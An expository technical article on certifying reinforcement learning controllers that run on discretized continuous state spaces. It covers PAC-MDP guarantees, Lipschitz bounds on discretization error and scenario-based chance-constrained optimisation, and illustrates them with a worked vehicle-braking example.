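# Chance-constrained optimisation for certifying discretized reinforcement learning in safety-critical systems

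## Why a learning guarantee needs a certified discretization

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns by trial and error how to control a system. At each step the algorithm observes the system's state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and it tries to find a rule for choosing actions that maximises the total reward over time. Researchers have applied the method to robots, vehicles and medical treatment, where one bad action can injure someone, so good average performance is a poor basis for approval. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of the theory, gives the example of a clinical trial, which cannot assign patients to a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds while an algorithm is still learning.

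Some reinforcement learning algorithms have proofs of how much experience they need to perform close to the best possible. These proofs cover systems with finitely many states, but a car's position and a patient's glucose level vary continuously. To use the proofs, an engineer must first divide the continuous states into finitely many cells. This discretization introduces its own error. Chance-constrained optimisation, in which some requirements need hold only with a given probability, offers a way to choose cells that keep the error within a bound, and to attach a stated confidence to that bound.

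### Values, Q-learning and the PAC-MDP guarantee

The usual model of the control problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, define a finite MDP by five things: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability T(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution of rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward for every step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action alone, however the system got there. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and its value at a state is the discounted reward it can expect from there:

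V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s, follow π ]

The best achievable value from state s is V*(s), and Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent with the table of Q* can act optimally by picking the action with the largest entry for the current state.

Q-learning estimates this table without knowing the transition probabilities. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves one entry towards what it has just observed:

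Q(s,a) ← (1 − η) Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) ]

Here η is a step size between 0 and 1. If the step sizes shrink at the right rate and the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often, the table converges to Q*.

A PAC-MDP algorithm ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes") has a guarantee that covers finite experience, not just the limit. The guarantee is stated in terms of a value error α and a learning failure probability δ. Call a step bad if the algorithm's policy at that step has a value more than α below the optimal value V*(s) of the current state s. The algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for every choice of α and δ, the number of bad steps in the whole run stays below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/α, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ), with probability at least 1 − δ. *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl, Li and colleagues, 2006)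 explains that δ cannot be zero because random noise can mislead any algorithm about the system it is learning. The paper also presents Delayed Q-learning, the first PAC-MDP algorithm that stores no model of the environment. It collects a fixed number of samples for a state-action pair before it tries to change that pair's value estimate.

This definition does not limit when the bad steps come or how bad they are, as Strehl and colleagues acknowledge in the 2009 paper. A controller could satisfy it and still make a fatal last bad step years into service. Prashant and Easwaran (2025), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Sample-Efficiency using Local Approximation*, use a version better suited to certification. After a number of steps t that is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the learned value function must satisfy P(|V_t(s) − V*(s)| < α) > 1 − δ at every state s. An engineer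 can train a component to that point, freeze it and then deploy it. But the requirement only bounds the error of the value estimate, so a further argument must link the estimate to the policy.

### Why the states must be finite in number

The proofs work by counting visits to state-action pairs. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) treats a pair as known once the learner has tried it m times, after which statistical inequalities bound the error in the estimates for that pair. While the policy is still bad, it must have some minimum chance of soon reaching an unknown pair. S states and A actions allow at most S·A·m visits to unknown pairs, so the policy can be bad for only a limited number of steps. The argument fails on a continuum because a vehicle practically never returns to exactly the same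 position and speed, so no pair ever becomes known. The dependence on the number of states is not specific to this proof technique, since Strehl and colleagues also proved a worst-case lower bound that grows with that number for every algorithm.

Learning guarantees are possible for infinite state spaces if the problem has structure. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an online list of results in the field, includes a 2003 proof by Sham Kakade, Michael Kearns and John Langford for spaces in which distances between states carry information. In *Adaptive Discretization-based Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces*, Kar and Singh (2024) assumed that rewards and transitions change only gradually with the state. They refined the cells during learning and bounded the accumulated loss against an α-optimal policy by a term that grows logarithmically with time. This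 smoothness also makes it reasonable to treat neighbouring states as one.

The standard objection to avoiding this difficulty with a very fine grid, given in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. Dividing each of six coordinates, a modest number for an aircraft, into one hundred intervals already gives 10¹² cells, and the learner needs experience in all of them. The grid must therefore be coarse in some regions, and the choice of regions matters.

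### A vehicle that learns perfectly and brakes too late

For example, a vehicle approaches a wall at 20 metres per second. Its brakes decelerate it at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. Every half second, the controller either drives on or brakes. Driving on brings the vehicle 10 metres closer to the wall and earns a reward of 1, but hitting the wall at full speed gives a reward of −10. Braking ends the run. The reward for braking is 0 if at least 25 metres remain and −6 otherwise, because the vehicle still hits the wall. The discount factor is 0.9.

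The decision is simple for a controller with an exact distance measurement. At 35 metres or more, it should drive on. Between 25 and 35 metres, it should brake, because driving another 10 metres would leave too little room to stop. Below 25 metres, it cannot avoid a collision.

Now cut the position into two cells, "far" (more than 20 and up to 100 metres) and "near" (20 metres or less). The best action changes at 35 metres, inside the far cell. Suppose that the training runs visit all positions equally often. In the near cell braking always costs 6, while driving on has a value of −7.2, since half of the positions lead straight into the wall. In the far cell braking has an average value of −0.375, because one position in sixteen is already too close. Driving on earns 1 and leads back into the far cell with probability 7/8 and into the near cell with probability 1/8:

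V(far) = 1 + 0.9 × [ 7/8 × V(far) + 1/8 × (−6) ], so V(far) ≈ 1.53

The best policy for the finite problem is thus to drive on when far and brake when near. Q-learning converges to exactly this policy, with no learning error. On the road, the vehicle first brakes at 20 metres or less, and every run ends in a collision. Starting from 95 metres, it passes 25 metres without braking, brakes at 15 metres and hits the wall at about 12.6 metres per second.

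More training data would not change the result, but moving the boundary from 20 to 35 metres would. The learner still has two cells and the same policy for each, but the vehicle now brakes somewhere between 25 and 35 metres and stops on every run that begins in the far cell. The finite problem's values are still wrong. It assigns the near cell about −4.3, an average lowered by positions from which no action could stop the vehicle in time, whereas a vehicle that arrives from the far cell gets 0. A test of value error could therefore reject a grouping even though the vehicle drives well under it.

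*Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (Kara, Saldi and Yüksel, 2021) proves the general result behind the example. Under mild conditions, Q-learning on cells converges to the exact solution of a finite MDP whose costs and transitions are averages over each cell, weighted by how often the exploring learner visits each part of it. Convergence needed a proof because the sequence of cells is not itself Markov. In the example, a vehicle that has spent seven steps in the far cell is much more likely to leave it next than one that has just set out, but the cell's name does not record how long the vehicle has been there. Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations*, point out that guarantees exist both for learning and for shrinking the state space, but that they cannot simply be combined.

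The weights alone can change what the vehicle learns to do, even when the road and the brakes stay the same. If the boundary is again at 20 metres, but the training runs spend a quarter of their far-cell visits between 20 and 30 metres instead of an eighth, spread evenly over that stretch, driving on in the far cell looks worse than braking. The learned vehicle then stops as soon as it sets out.

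*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State-Spaces Through Discretization* (2025), by Mohit Prashant and Arvind Easwaran, addresses the problem that PAC-MDP guarantees do not hold on an arbitrarily discretized environment. Prashant and Easwaran choose the map from states to cells, which they call a bucketing function, by solving an optimisation problem with probabilistic constraints.

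### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

Let θ describe a candidate discretization and let ξ be a random case, for instance a state together with the transition that follows it. Let g(θ, ξ) be the discretization error in that case minus the error the engineer is willing to allow. A chance constraint is the requirement

P[ g(θ, ξ) ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1 − ε

and a chance-constrained problem asks for the best θ that meets it, for example the one with the fewest cells. The violation probability ε is the share of new cases in which the error may exceed the allowance.

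Nobody knows the distribution of ξ in practice. The engineer draws N independent samples, called scenarios, and checks the constraint on those. An unlucky draw can make a bad discretization look good, so the certificate needs a second probability, the confidence 1 − β that the draw has not misled the engineer. Suppose a discretization, fixed before the draw, in truth breaks the constraint in more than 1 per cent of cases. The chance that 459 scenarios reveal no violation is then below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, just under 1 per cent. A clean result on 459 scenarios therefore certifies ε = 0.01 with confidence 0.99. (A discretization that the engineer picks after looking at the scenarios needs a stronger argument.)

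Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use the same two layers for a different purpose, the safety of a finished policy, and write δ for the confidence. Notation varies considerably in this literature. For example, Kara and colleagues write β for the discount factor. From here on, each letter has the meaning given in the table.

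| Symbol | Name | What the probability is over | Letter in the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | value error | nothing; it is a tolerance in units of value | ε in Strehl and colleagues and in Steier |
| ε | violation probability | one new random case | ε₁ and ε₂ in Prashant and Easwaran |
| 1 − β | confidence | the N scenarios behind the certificate | δ in Prashant and Easwaran |
| δ | learning failure probability | the experience of the learner on the finite MDP | δ in Strehl and colleagues and in Trapasso and colleagues |

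More scenarios can reduce ε or β but not δ, which depends on how long the learner trains. Unlike β and δ, ε still matters when the sampled scenarios are representative and the learner succeeds, because a fraction of up to ε of cases may still lie outside the bound.

### Constraints on the cells and constraints on the policy

Chance constraints also appear in "safe" reinforcement learning, which restricts what the policy may do, but their role there has little to do with discretization. According to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), a common approach is to keep the expected sum of a safety cost over a run below a threshold. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) object in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that such a limit can allow a violation in every run, provided the violations are small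 enough in total. For example, a policy that takes exactly one unsafe step in every run complies with a budget of one unsafe step per run.

They ask instead that the whole trajectory stay inside a safe set with high probability, which is a chance constraint on the policy. (Here ε is the probability that a run violates this constraint; they write it as δ.) If the expected share of safe steps in a run of 100 steps is at least 1 − ε/100, then the probability of a fully safe run is at least 1 − ε. The converse does not hold. A policy that is unsafe throughout 1 per cent of its runs and safe in the rest meets the trajectory constraint with ε = 0.01, but its expected share of unsafe steps is 100 times the limit. Mestres and colleagues handle both kinds of constraint in one training method, which they tried on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

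When the constraint concerns the discretization, the engineer varies the map from states to cells, and a violation means that the finite problem misdescribes the environment in some case, whether or not anything crashes. Conversely, a small violation probability over states gives little assurance about runs. In the braking example with the boundary at 20 metres, the positions where driving on is the wrong choice and braking would still work make up one tenth of the road, yet every run that starts at 35 metres or beyond lands in that stretch exactly once. The value of ε therefore means little until the certificate specifies whether the random case is a state, a transition or a whole trajectory.

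### What a certificate has to establish

Trapasso and colleagues set out how the errors add up for a learner that works on cells. Write M for the real problem, M̄ for the finite one, and h(s) for the cell of state s. (Their tasks also carry a small memory of past events, left out here.) For a learned policy π,

|V_M^π(s) − V_M*(s)| ≤ |V_M^π(s) − V_M̄^π(h(s))| + |V_M̄^π(h(s)) − V_M̄*(h(s))| + |V_M̄*(h(s)) − V_M*(s)|

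The first and third terms on the right are discretization error, and the second is learning error. For the vehicle at 25 metres, with the boundary at 20 metres, the three terms are 5.93, 0 and 1.53. The actual loss is 4.4, all of it due to discretization.

The first claim in a certificate is therefore that the discretization error is bounded. Trapasso and colleagues assume this bound, and their guarantee holds if no cell is too wide and the environment changes smoothly with the state. Because a randomised procedure builds their cells, they add to δ the probability that the cells break this condition, but leave quantifying that probability to future work. Choosing the cells by chance-constrained optimisation is meant to quantify it with an explicit ε and β.

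The second claim is that the learning error is bounded. The PAC-MDP proof shows that, for the finite problem, this claim fails with probability at most δ. If the first claim fails with probability at most β, both hold with probability at least 1 − β − δ.

The third is that the samples represent deployment. Prashant and Easwaran list this among their assumptions in the 2026 paper and call it "trivial", although their introduction names differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to safety. It is hard to secure. If the vehicle with the repaired boundary at 35 metres drives on a wet road that halves its braking power, it needs 50 metres to stop. It still brakes between 25 and 35 metres, so it hits the wall. The certified values of α, ε, β and δ do not change, because all four refer to the dry road where the engineer collected the scenarios.

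## Proofs that bound the discretization error at every state

Some proofs bound the discretization error at every state by assuming that rewards and transitions change only gradually with the state. They use no samples, so they have no violation probability ε or confidence 1 − β. Given limits on how fast rewards and transitions change, an engineer can calculate how narrow the cells must be. A sampled certificate is worth having only where this calculation is impossible or requires too many cells.

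### How steep the value function can be

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between them. For the expected reward r(s,a) the assumption is that, for every action a and any two states s and s′ at distance d(s,s′),

|r(s,a) − r(s′,a)| ≤ L_r d(s,s′)

The next state is random, so the matching assumption for transitions needs a distance between probability distributions. The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. It also equals the largest difference between the two distributions in the expected value of any function with Lipschitz constant 1. The assumption is

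W( T(·|s,a), T(·|s′,a) ) ≤ L_p d(s,s′)

Kara and colleagues show that if the next state is a function f of the current state, the action and random noise, and f is Lipschitz in the state for every value of the noise, then L_p is at most the Lipschitz constant of f. With L_p = 0.9, two copies of a system that start 1 metre apart and receive the same action and noise would be at most 0.9 metres apart one step later.

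These two constants limit how steep the optimal value function V* can be. To see this, compute V* by repeated improvement, starting from V₀ = 0:

V_{k+1}(s) = max_a ( r(s,a) + γ E[ V_k(next state) | s, a ] )

Suppose V_k has Lipschitz constant L_k. Shifting the starting state by a distance d changes the reward by at most L_r d and the expected next value by at most L_k L_p d. Taking the maximum over actions cannot enlarge the change, so V_{k+1} has constant L_r + γL_p L_k. From zero, the constants grow as L_r(1 + γL_p + (γL_p)² + …). If γL_p is below 1, this sum converges and V* has the constant

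L_V = L_r / (1 − γL_p)

### From steepness to a number of cells

Let V̂ be the optimal value function of the finite problem, which is constant on each cell, and let Δ be the diameter of the widest cell. Write e for the largest gap between V̂ and V* at any state. One step of the calculation at a state s contributes two errors. The finite problem averages rewards and transitions over points up to Δ away from s, which changes the result by at most (L_r + γL_p L_V)Δ, and this equals L_VΔ. It then continues with V̂ in place of V*, which adds at most γe. Therefore e ≤ L_VΔ + γe, and at every state

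|V̂(s) − V*(s)| ≤ L_VΔ / (1 − γ)

Kara and colleagues prove this for bounded state spaces. They also bound the loss of the policy, which is what an engineer deploys. The same argument puts the finite problem's estimate for each action within e of Q*(s,a). The policy takes the action with the highest estimate, so its choice can be worse than the best action by 2e if one estimate is e too high and the other e too low. It can lose this much at every step, and the discounted sum of the losses is at most 2e/(1 − γ):

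V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2L_VΔ / (1 − γ)²

With L_r = 1, L_p = 0.9, γ = 0.9 and every coordinate scaled to run from 0 to 1, L_V is 1/0.19, or about 5.26. Guaranteeing a value error of at most 0.1 then requires Δ ≤ 0.0019, or about 530 cells per dimension. At γ = 0.9 the policy bound is 20 times the value bound, so the same guarantee for the policy needs cells one-twentieth as wide.

| Dimensions of the state | Cells for a value error of 0.1 | Cells for a policy loss of 0.1 |
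|---|---|---|
| 1 | 530 | 10,500 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁸ |
| 4 | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 6 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

(Distance here means the largest difference in any one coordinate. With ordinary straight-line distance, the four-dimensional counts are 16 times higher.)

An accuracy of 0.1 is not extreme, since it is 1 per cent of the range of values, which is 0 to 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. In four dimensions, a simulator running a million steps per second would need 22 hours to enter each cell in the middle column once, and almost 390 years to do the same for the right-hand column. A PAC-MDP algorithm has to try every action many times in each cell.

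### Dynamics that drive states apart

The condition γL_p < 1 fails for many systems that are hard to control. One example is the mountain car, a standard test problem in which the car's engine is too weak to climb straight out of a valley, so the car must first rock back and forth. *How to discretize continuous state-action spaces in Q-learning* (Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud, 2024) uses a version in which the slope of the hill changes the car's speed at every step. Near the crest, two cars on opposite sides roll apart, and linearising the equations there shows that some small differences between states grow by a factor of about 1.087 per step. Changing the distance metric cannot bring L_p below that factor. With γ = 0.99, as in one of the paper's experiments, γL_p is at least 1.07, so the formula for L_V does not apply.

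Fixing the number of steps removes the need for the condition. *Adaptive Discretization in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Sinclair, Banerjee and Yu, 2022) studies runs of H steps without discounting, for which L_V = L_r(1 + L_p + L_p² + … + L_p^H). This sum is always finite, but at L_p = 1.1 and H = 100 it makes L_V about 150,000 times L_r.

Strong randomness can also replace the condition. In *Approximations and Learning for Continuous State and Action MDPs*, Kara and Yüksel (2023) study the average cost per step over an unlimited run. If L_p is below 1, the error in that average is proportional to the cell size. Otherwise, they assume that at each step, with probability at least 1 − κ, the next state comes from a distribution that depends on neither the current state nor the action. The error is then at most proportional to the cell size raised to a power q, for any q between 0 and 1 with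 L_p < (1/κ)^((1−q)/q). With κ = 1/2 and L_p = 2, q must be below 1/2, so cutting the bound tenfold requires cells more than a hundred times narrower. Few machines satisfy the assumption. An aircraft's next position, for example, always depends on its present one.

### Counting how often each cell matters

In all these bounds the widest cell sets the error, even if no run ever enters it. Kara and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected error along a run. Let ℓ(s) be the average distance from s to the points of its own cell, weighted as in the finite problem. From a starting state s₀,

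|V̂(s₀) − V*(s₀)| ≤ C × Σ_t γ^t max_π E[ ℓ(s_t) ], with C = L_r + γL_TV R/(1 − γ)

Here R is the largest absolute reward, and the maximum is over all policies, so a wide cell adds little to the bound only if no policy can reach it often. The policy's loss is at most twice this bound, a much smaller multiplier from value error to policy loss than the factor of 20 above.

The constant L_TV makes the bound loose. It is the Lipschitz constant of the transitions in total variation distance, defined as twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A machine without noise usually has no such constant, because even starting points a micrometre apart lead to different next points, and the distributions are then as far apart as they can be. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the dynamics otherwise preserve distances, L_TV is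 about 0.8/σ. With σ = 0.01, R = 1 and the earlier values of L_r and γ, C is about 720, compared with 5.26 for L_V. Counting visits then improves the bound only if the typical width of the visited cells is less than about a hundredth of the width of the widest cell.

For unbounded state spaces, however, some weighting is unavoidable, because at least one cell must be infinitely wide. In *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning*, Biçer, Kara and Yüksel (2025) assume that the system tends to return from far away, in the sense that the m-th power of its distance from the origin shrinks on average by a fixed proportion at each step, apart from an added constant. They construct n cells in k dimensions with an error bound proportional to n^(−(1−1/m)/k). For m = 2 and k = 4, halving the bound takes 256 times as many cells, compared with 16 times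 on a bounded space.

They also take the maximum only over policies that apply the same rule at every step, so the bound depends on the share of discounted time such a policy spends in each region. An engineer who knows the model can choose both the cells and the weights inside them, but during learning the exploring policy fixes the weights.

### Cells that split where the data are

Sinclair and colleagues let the learner refine the discretization. Their algorithm partitions the state-action space, starting with a single cell that covers all of it. At each step, the learner picks the cell with the highest optimistic value estimate among those containing the current state and takes an action from it. It splits a cell once the statistical uncertainty of the cell's estimate falls below the cell's diameter, because the cell's width is then the larger source of error. Splitting earlier would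 only spread the data thinner.

They measure the benefit by regret, the total reward lost over K runs compared with optimal behaviour. For Q-learning on a fixed grid, the best earlier bound grows as K^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d is the number of state and action dimensions combined. The adaptive version replaces d with the "zooming dimension" z, which describes how many small cells are needed to cover only the near-optimal combinations of state and action. With four state dimensions and two action dimensions, d is 6. If every state also has a single best action and the value curves down sharply around it, z is at most 5. Reducing the bound on the average loss per run tenfold then takes 10⁷ times as many runs, compared with 10⁸ times as many for the fixed grid. The adaptive version also uses less memory. After 10⁸ runs, its table has on the order of 10⁶ entries per time step, while the fixed-grid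 method needs 10⁸.

Nearly all of the provable saving comes from the actions. Sinclair and colleagues prove that z is never less than the number of state dimensions minus one, and they acknowledge that they cannot show a gain in the state dimension. The provable saving is therefore almost zero for a controller that only chooses between braking and driving on. The practical saving may still be large, because in their simulations the algorithm refined only the regions of the state space that the optimal policy visits.

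This kind of saving is awkward for certification. Regret is the sum of losses during training, and the algorithm keeps it low by leaving rarely visited regions coarsely discretized. If a gust pushes an aircraft into such a region, the regret bound gives no useful limit on how badly the policy acts there.

### Upper and lower Q-tables

Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud compute bounds cell by cell. Their method comes from symbolic control, which replaces a continuous system by a finite one that covers all of its possible behaviour. They assume deterministic dynamics that the engineer knows. For each cell c and action a, they use the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics to find every cell c′ in which the next state could land. They also record the highest and lowest reward available in the cell. Two Q-tables then satisfy

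Q_up(c,a) = r_max(c,a) + γ max_{c′} max_b Q_up(c′,b)

Q_low(c,a) = r_min(c,a) + γ min_{c′} max_b Q_low(c′,b)

The true Q-value of every state in the cell lies between the cell's lower and upper table entries. The proof is by induction. If the bounds hold for the next state, they hold for the current one, because the reward and the next state both lie within the ranges used. The proof requires neither γL_p < 1 nor a continuous reward. A policy that follows the lower table also earns at least the value in that table from every state of the cell, so the policy's guarantee needs no additional error term.

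Because every step assumes the best or worst successor, the gap between the tables can become very wide. On the mountain car with γ = 0.5, where all values lie between −2 and 0, Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud found a largest gap of 2 with 40 intervals per coordinate and three possible inputs. This is the full range, so the tables gave no information for at least one cell and action. With 160 intervals per coordinate and twelve inputs, the gap was still 0.86, or 43 per cent of the range, even though the problem has only two state dimensions and very heavy discounting. (They also gave the whole goal cell the reward that only the goal position earns, so strictly the bounds apply to a slightly easier task.) Yet at γ = 0.99, policies from both tables drove the car to the top of the hill, so a policy can work well long before anyone can prove that it does.

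### The gridding error in a safety probability

Many safety requirements limit the probability of entering a forbidden region, whatever the value of the policy. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* contains a worst-case bound for this quantity. Suppose a policy stays safe for H steps with some probability on the grid. On the real system that probability is lower by at most

H × h × (number of cells) × (volume of the largest cell) × Δ

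where h is the Lipschitz constant of the transition density in the current state. On a regular grid, the two middle factors multiply to roughly the volume of the safe region. The engineer can add this margin to the requirement on the grid, and the real system then meets the original requirement.

The margin is very large in the paper's own experiment. A simulated vehicle moves for 15 steps in a square of side 10, divided into cells of side 0.2, with random disturbances of standard deviation about 0.16 in each coordinate. The probability density of these disturbances changes by up to about 24 per unit of distance. The formula gives a possible loss of 15 × 24 × 100 × 0.28, or about 10,000, in a probability that cannot exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would require around 2.5 × 10¹³ cells for the vehicle's position alone. The researchers instead measured the safety of each policy by running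 1,000 simulations.

### The error from discretizing time

A finite MDP moves in steps, while a vehicle moves continuously and covers some distance between decisions. Bayraktar and Kara (2023), in *Approximate Q-Learning for Controlled Diffusion Processes and its Near Optimality*, bound the combined error for systems that evolve under continuous random disturbances. Let τ be the time step, and let w be the sum of the largest rounding errors in state and action. For small τ, the loss of the learned policy is at most a constant times

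√τ + w/τ + τ^(1/4)

The last term is the error from holding each action fixed for a whole step. The middle term grows as the steps get shorter, so faster sampling on an unchanged grid can make the guarantee worse. To halve the bound, τ must shrink 16-fold and w 32-fold, which in four dimensions means about a million times as many state cells. If the dynamics and costs are smooth enough, τ can replace τ^(1/4) in the bound, and halving it takes only about 4,000 times as many cells. The state-rounding part of the proof also requires discounting to outweigh the rate at which trajectories spread apart, a continuous-time version of γL_p < 1.

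Pham, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Discretization Error from Regularized Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time Stochastic Control*, discretize only time, not the states. They take a policy computed for discrete steps, apply it in continuous time and bound the loss. Their policies are randomised because, as in many current algorithms, the learner receives a bonus of weight λ for unpredictable actions. A small λ brings the policy closer to the true optimum but magnifies the effect of the time step. With the best choice of λ, the bound is roughly τ^(1/(m+1)), apart from logarithmic factors, where τ is the time step and m is the number of control inputs. For an aircraft with four inputs, halving the bound requires a time step about 32 times shorter. Certificates for finite MDPs usually treat the time step as fixed and omit this error.

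### Unknown constants, contacts and one bad region

All of these calculations need constants that cannot be safely estimated from data. The steepest slope between any two sampled states is only a lower bound on the true constant, since the slope may be steeper between samples. If an engineer sets L_p = 0.9 in the worked example but the true value is 1.05, the calculated error bound is 0.1 when it should be 0.35. If the true value is 1.12, the calculation cannot guarantee any bound.

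The constant is easy to get wrong even when the equations are known. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud measure distance by the largest coordinate difference and give the mountain car a constant of 1.0025. But two cars that differ by 0.01 in both position and velocity can differ by 0.02 in position one step later, so the constant must be at least 2. This error happens not to invalidate their successor sets, because they multiply the constant by the full width of a cell when half the width would be enough.

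For some systems no finite constant exists. A ball that hits the floor just before the end of a time step is moving upwards when the step ends, while a ball that starts slightly higher is still falling. Two arbitrarily close states can therefore lead to velocities of opposite sign. Robot feet, gear changes and switches between autopilot modes cause the same problem. In the braking example, the reward for driving on is discontinuous at 10 metres from the wall, so L_r does not exist either.

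Noise that acts before the contact can smooth the jump, because a small change in the ball's starting height then changes only the probability of a bounce. The total-variation constant is again about 0.8/σ, or 800 per metre when σ is 1 millimetre. For dynamics that are only continuous, Kara and colleagues prove that the error vanishes as the cells shrink. Their theorem gives no rate, so it cannot provide the cell size that a certificate needs.

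The constants must also hold everywhere, so a single steep region determines the grid for the whole space. Suppose the reward in the worked example has slope 1 except in one small corner, where it is 100. Then L_V rises from 5.26 to 526, and a uniform grid in four dimensions needs 10⁸ times as many cells. Refining only the corner hardly helps, because under the proof's assumptions any state may lead towards it. Far from the corner, the one-step error is still (1 + 0.81 × 526)Δ, or 427Δ, so the cells there can be only about a quarter wider than in the corner.

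A chance constraint can exclude the corner if less than a fraction ε of the sampled cases fall there, and the engineer can check the constraint without a Lipschitz constant. Whether the exclusion is acceptable depends on what happens in the corner, since steep rewards and sudden changes in the dynamics often occur where a vehicle hits something.

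## Proofs from sampled constraints

The earlier certificate from 459 clean scenarios holds only if the discretization was fixed before the scenarios were drawn. Engineers usually want to use the scenarios to choose the discretization, but a discretization chosen to fit a sample fits that sample better than it fits new cases. The scenario approach bounds how much worse the fit to new cases can be.

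### The problem and its sampled version

Write c(θ) for the cost of a discretization θ and v(θ) = P[ g(θ, ξ) > 0 ] for its violation probability. The chance-constrained problem is then to

minimise c(θ) subject to v(θ) ≤ ε

If there are several requirements, g stands for whichever is furthest from being met. In their review of solution methods, *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, Geng and Xie (2019) give two reasons why the problem is usually intractable. Computing v(θ) for even one candidate means integrating over every component of ξ, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The acceptable values of θ can also form separate regions. Suppose half of all cases require θ ≤ 1 and the other half θ ≥ 2. With ε = 0.5, every θ is acceptable except those between 1 and 2, and a solver that improves θ in small steps can get stuck on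 one side of the gap when the best θ is on the other. One of the few easy cases is a single linear constraint with Gaussian coefficients.

Robust optimisation avoids probabilities by enforcing the constraint for every possible ξ, which can be very expensive. In an example by Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, θ must be at least 1,000,000 in one case out of a million and at least 0 in all the others. The smallest robust solution is 1,000,000, but any ε above one in a million allows θ = 0. They proposed to draw N scenarios ξ₁, …, ξ_N instead and to

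minimise c(θ) subject to g(θ, ξ_i) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

This is an ordinary optimisation problem with N constraints. Its solution θ_N depends on the sampled constraints, so the violation probability v(θ_N) is also random, and v(θ_N) must be at most ε with confidence 1 − β.

### The scenario theorem

Suppose that θ consists of d real numbers, the cost is convex, g is convex in θ for every ξ, and the sampled problem has exactly one solution. (A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.) Calafiore and Campi proved that the average of v(θ_N) over the draws is then at most d/(N + 1). So N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1 scenarios are enough, but for ε = 0.05, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10 that is about 200 million.

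Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, found a far better bound:

P[ v(θ_N) > ε ] ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^{N−i}

Here C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. The right-hand side is the probability that an event of probability ε happens fewer than d times in N independent trials. Neither the distribution of ξ nor the number of components of ξ appears in it. If the sampled problem has several solutions, the theorem still holds with a fixed tie-break, such as taking the solution closest to the origin.

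One example finds the strip of smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 random points in a plane. The strip has three adjustable numbers: its slope, height and width. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵, the strip contains at least 99 per cent of the distribution that produced the points, whatever that distribution is.

### Why at most d scenarios matter

A scenario is a support constraint if removing it changes the solution. A convex problem with d variables has at most d support constraints, however large N is. This follows from Helly's theorem, which states that if finitely many convex sets in d dimensions have no point in common, then some d + 1 of them have no point in common. The theorem applies to the sets of θ that satisfy each scenario's constraint, together with the set of all θ with a lower objective value than the solution. These sets have no common point, since otherwise the solution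 would not be optimal. The scenario sets alone do share a point, namely the solution, so the d + 1 sets must include the lower-objective set and at most d scenario sets. Those scenarios alone exclude every θ with a lower objective value, so removing any other scenario leaves the solution unchanged.

The formula is easiest to understand for d = 1. Suppose the discretization is fixed and θ is the smallest allowance that covers its error in every scenario. Then θ equals the largest of these errors, so one scenario determines it. This allowance is too small for more than a fraction ε of new cases only if none of the N scenarios came from the worst fraction ε of cases, which has probability (1 − ε)^N, as the theorem gives. So 459 scenarios are again enough to certify ε = 0.01 with confidence 0.99, even though the engineer set the allowance after seeing them.

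For larger d, Campi and Garatti start with problems that always have exactly d support constraints. Pick any d scenarios, solve the problem with those alone, and let u be the violation probability of the result. These d scenarios are the support constraints of the full problem exactly when the other N − d scenarios are compatible with that result, which happens with probability (1 − u)^{N−d}. Exactly one of the C(N,d) possible groups is the supporting group, so the probabilities for all groups add up to 1:

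C(N,d) E[ (1 − u)^{N−d} ] = 1 for every N ≥ d

Only one distribution of u satisfies all of these equations, namely P(u ≤ x) = x^d. The full solution has a violation probability above ε when its supporting group has u > ε, so

P[ v(θ_N) > ε ] = C(N,d) ∫_ε^1 (1 − x)^{N−d} · d · x^{d−1} dx

Repeated integration by parts turns this into the sum in the theorem. The formula is therefore exact for these problems, and no one can improve it without further assumptions. Campi and Garatti then show that problems with fewer support constraints do at least as well.

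The proof covers only the optimal solution. Geng and Xie point out that other values of θ may satisfy all N scenarios without having the guarantee, so an engineer who stops the solver before it reaches the optimum cannot use the theorem.

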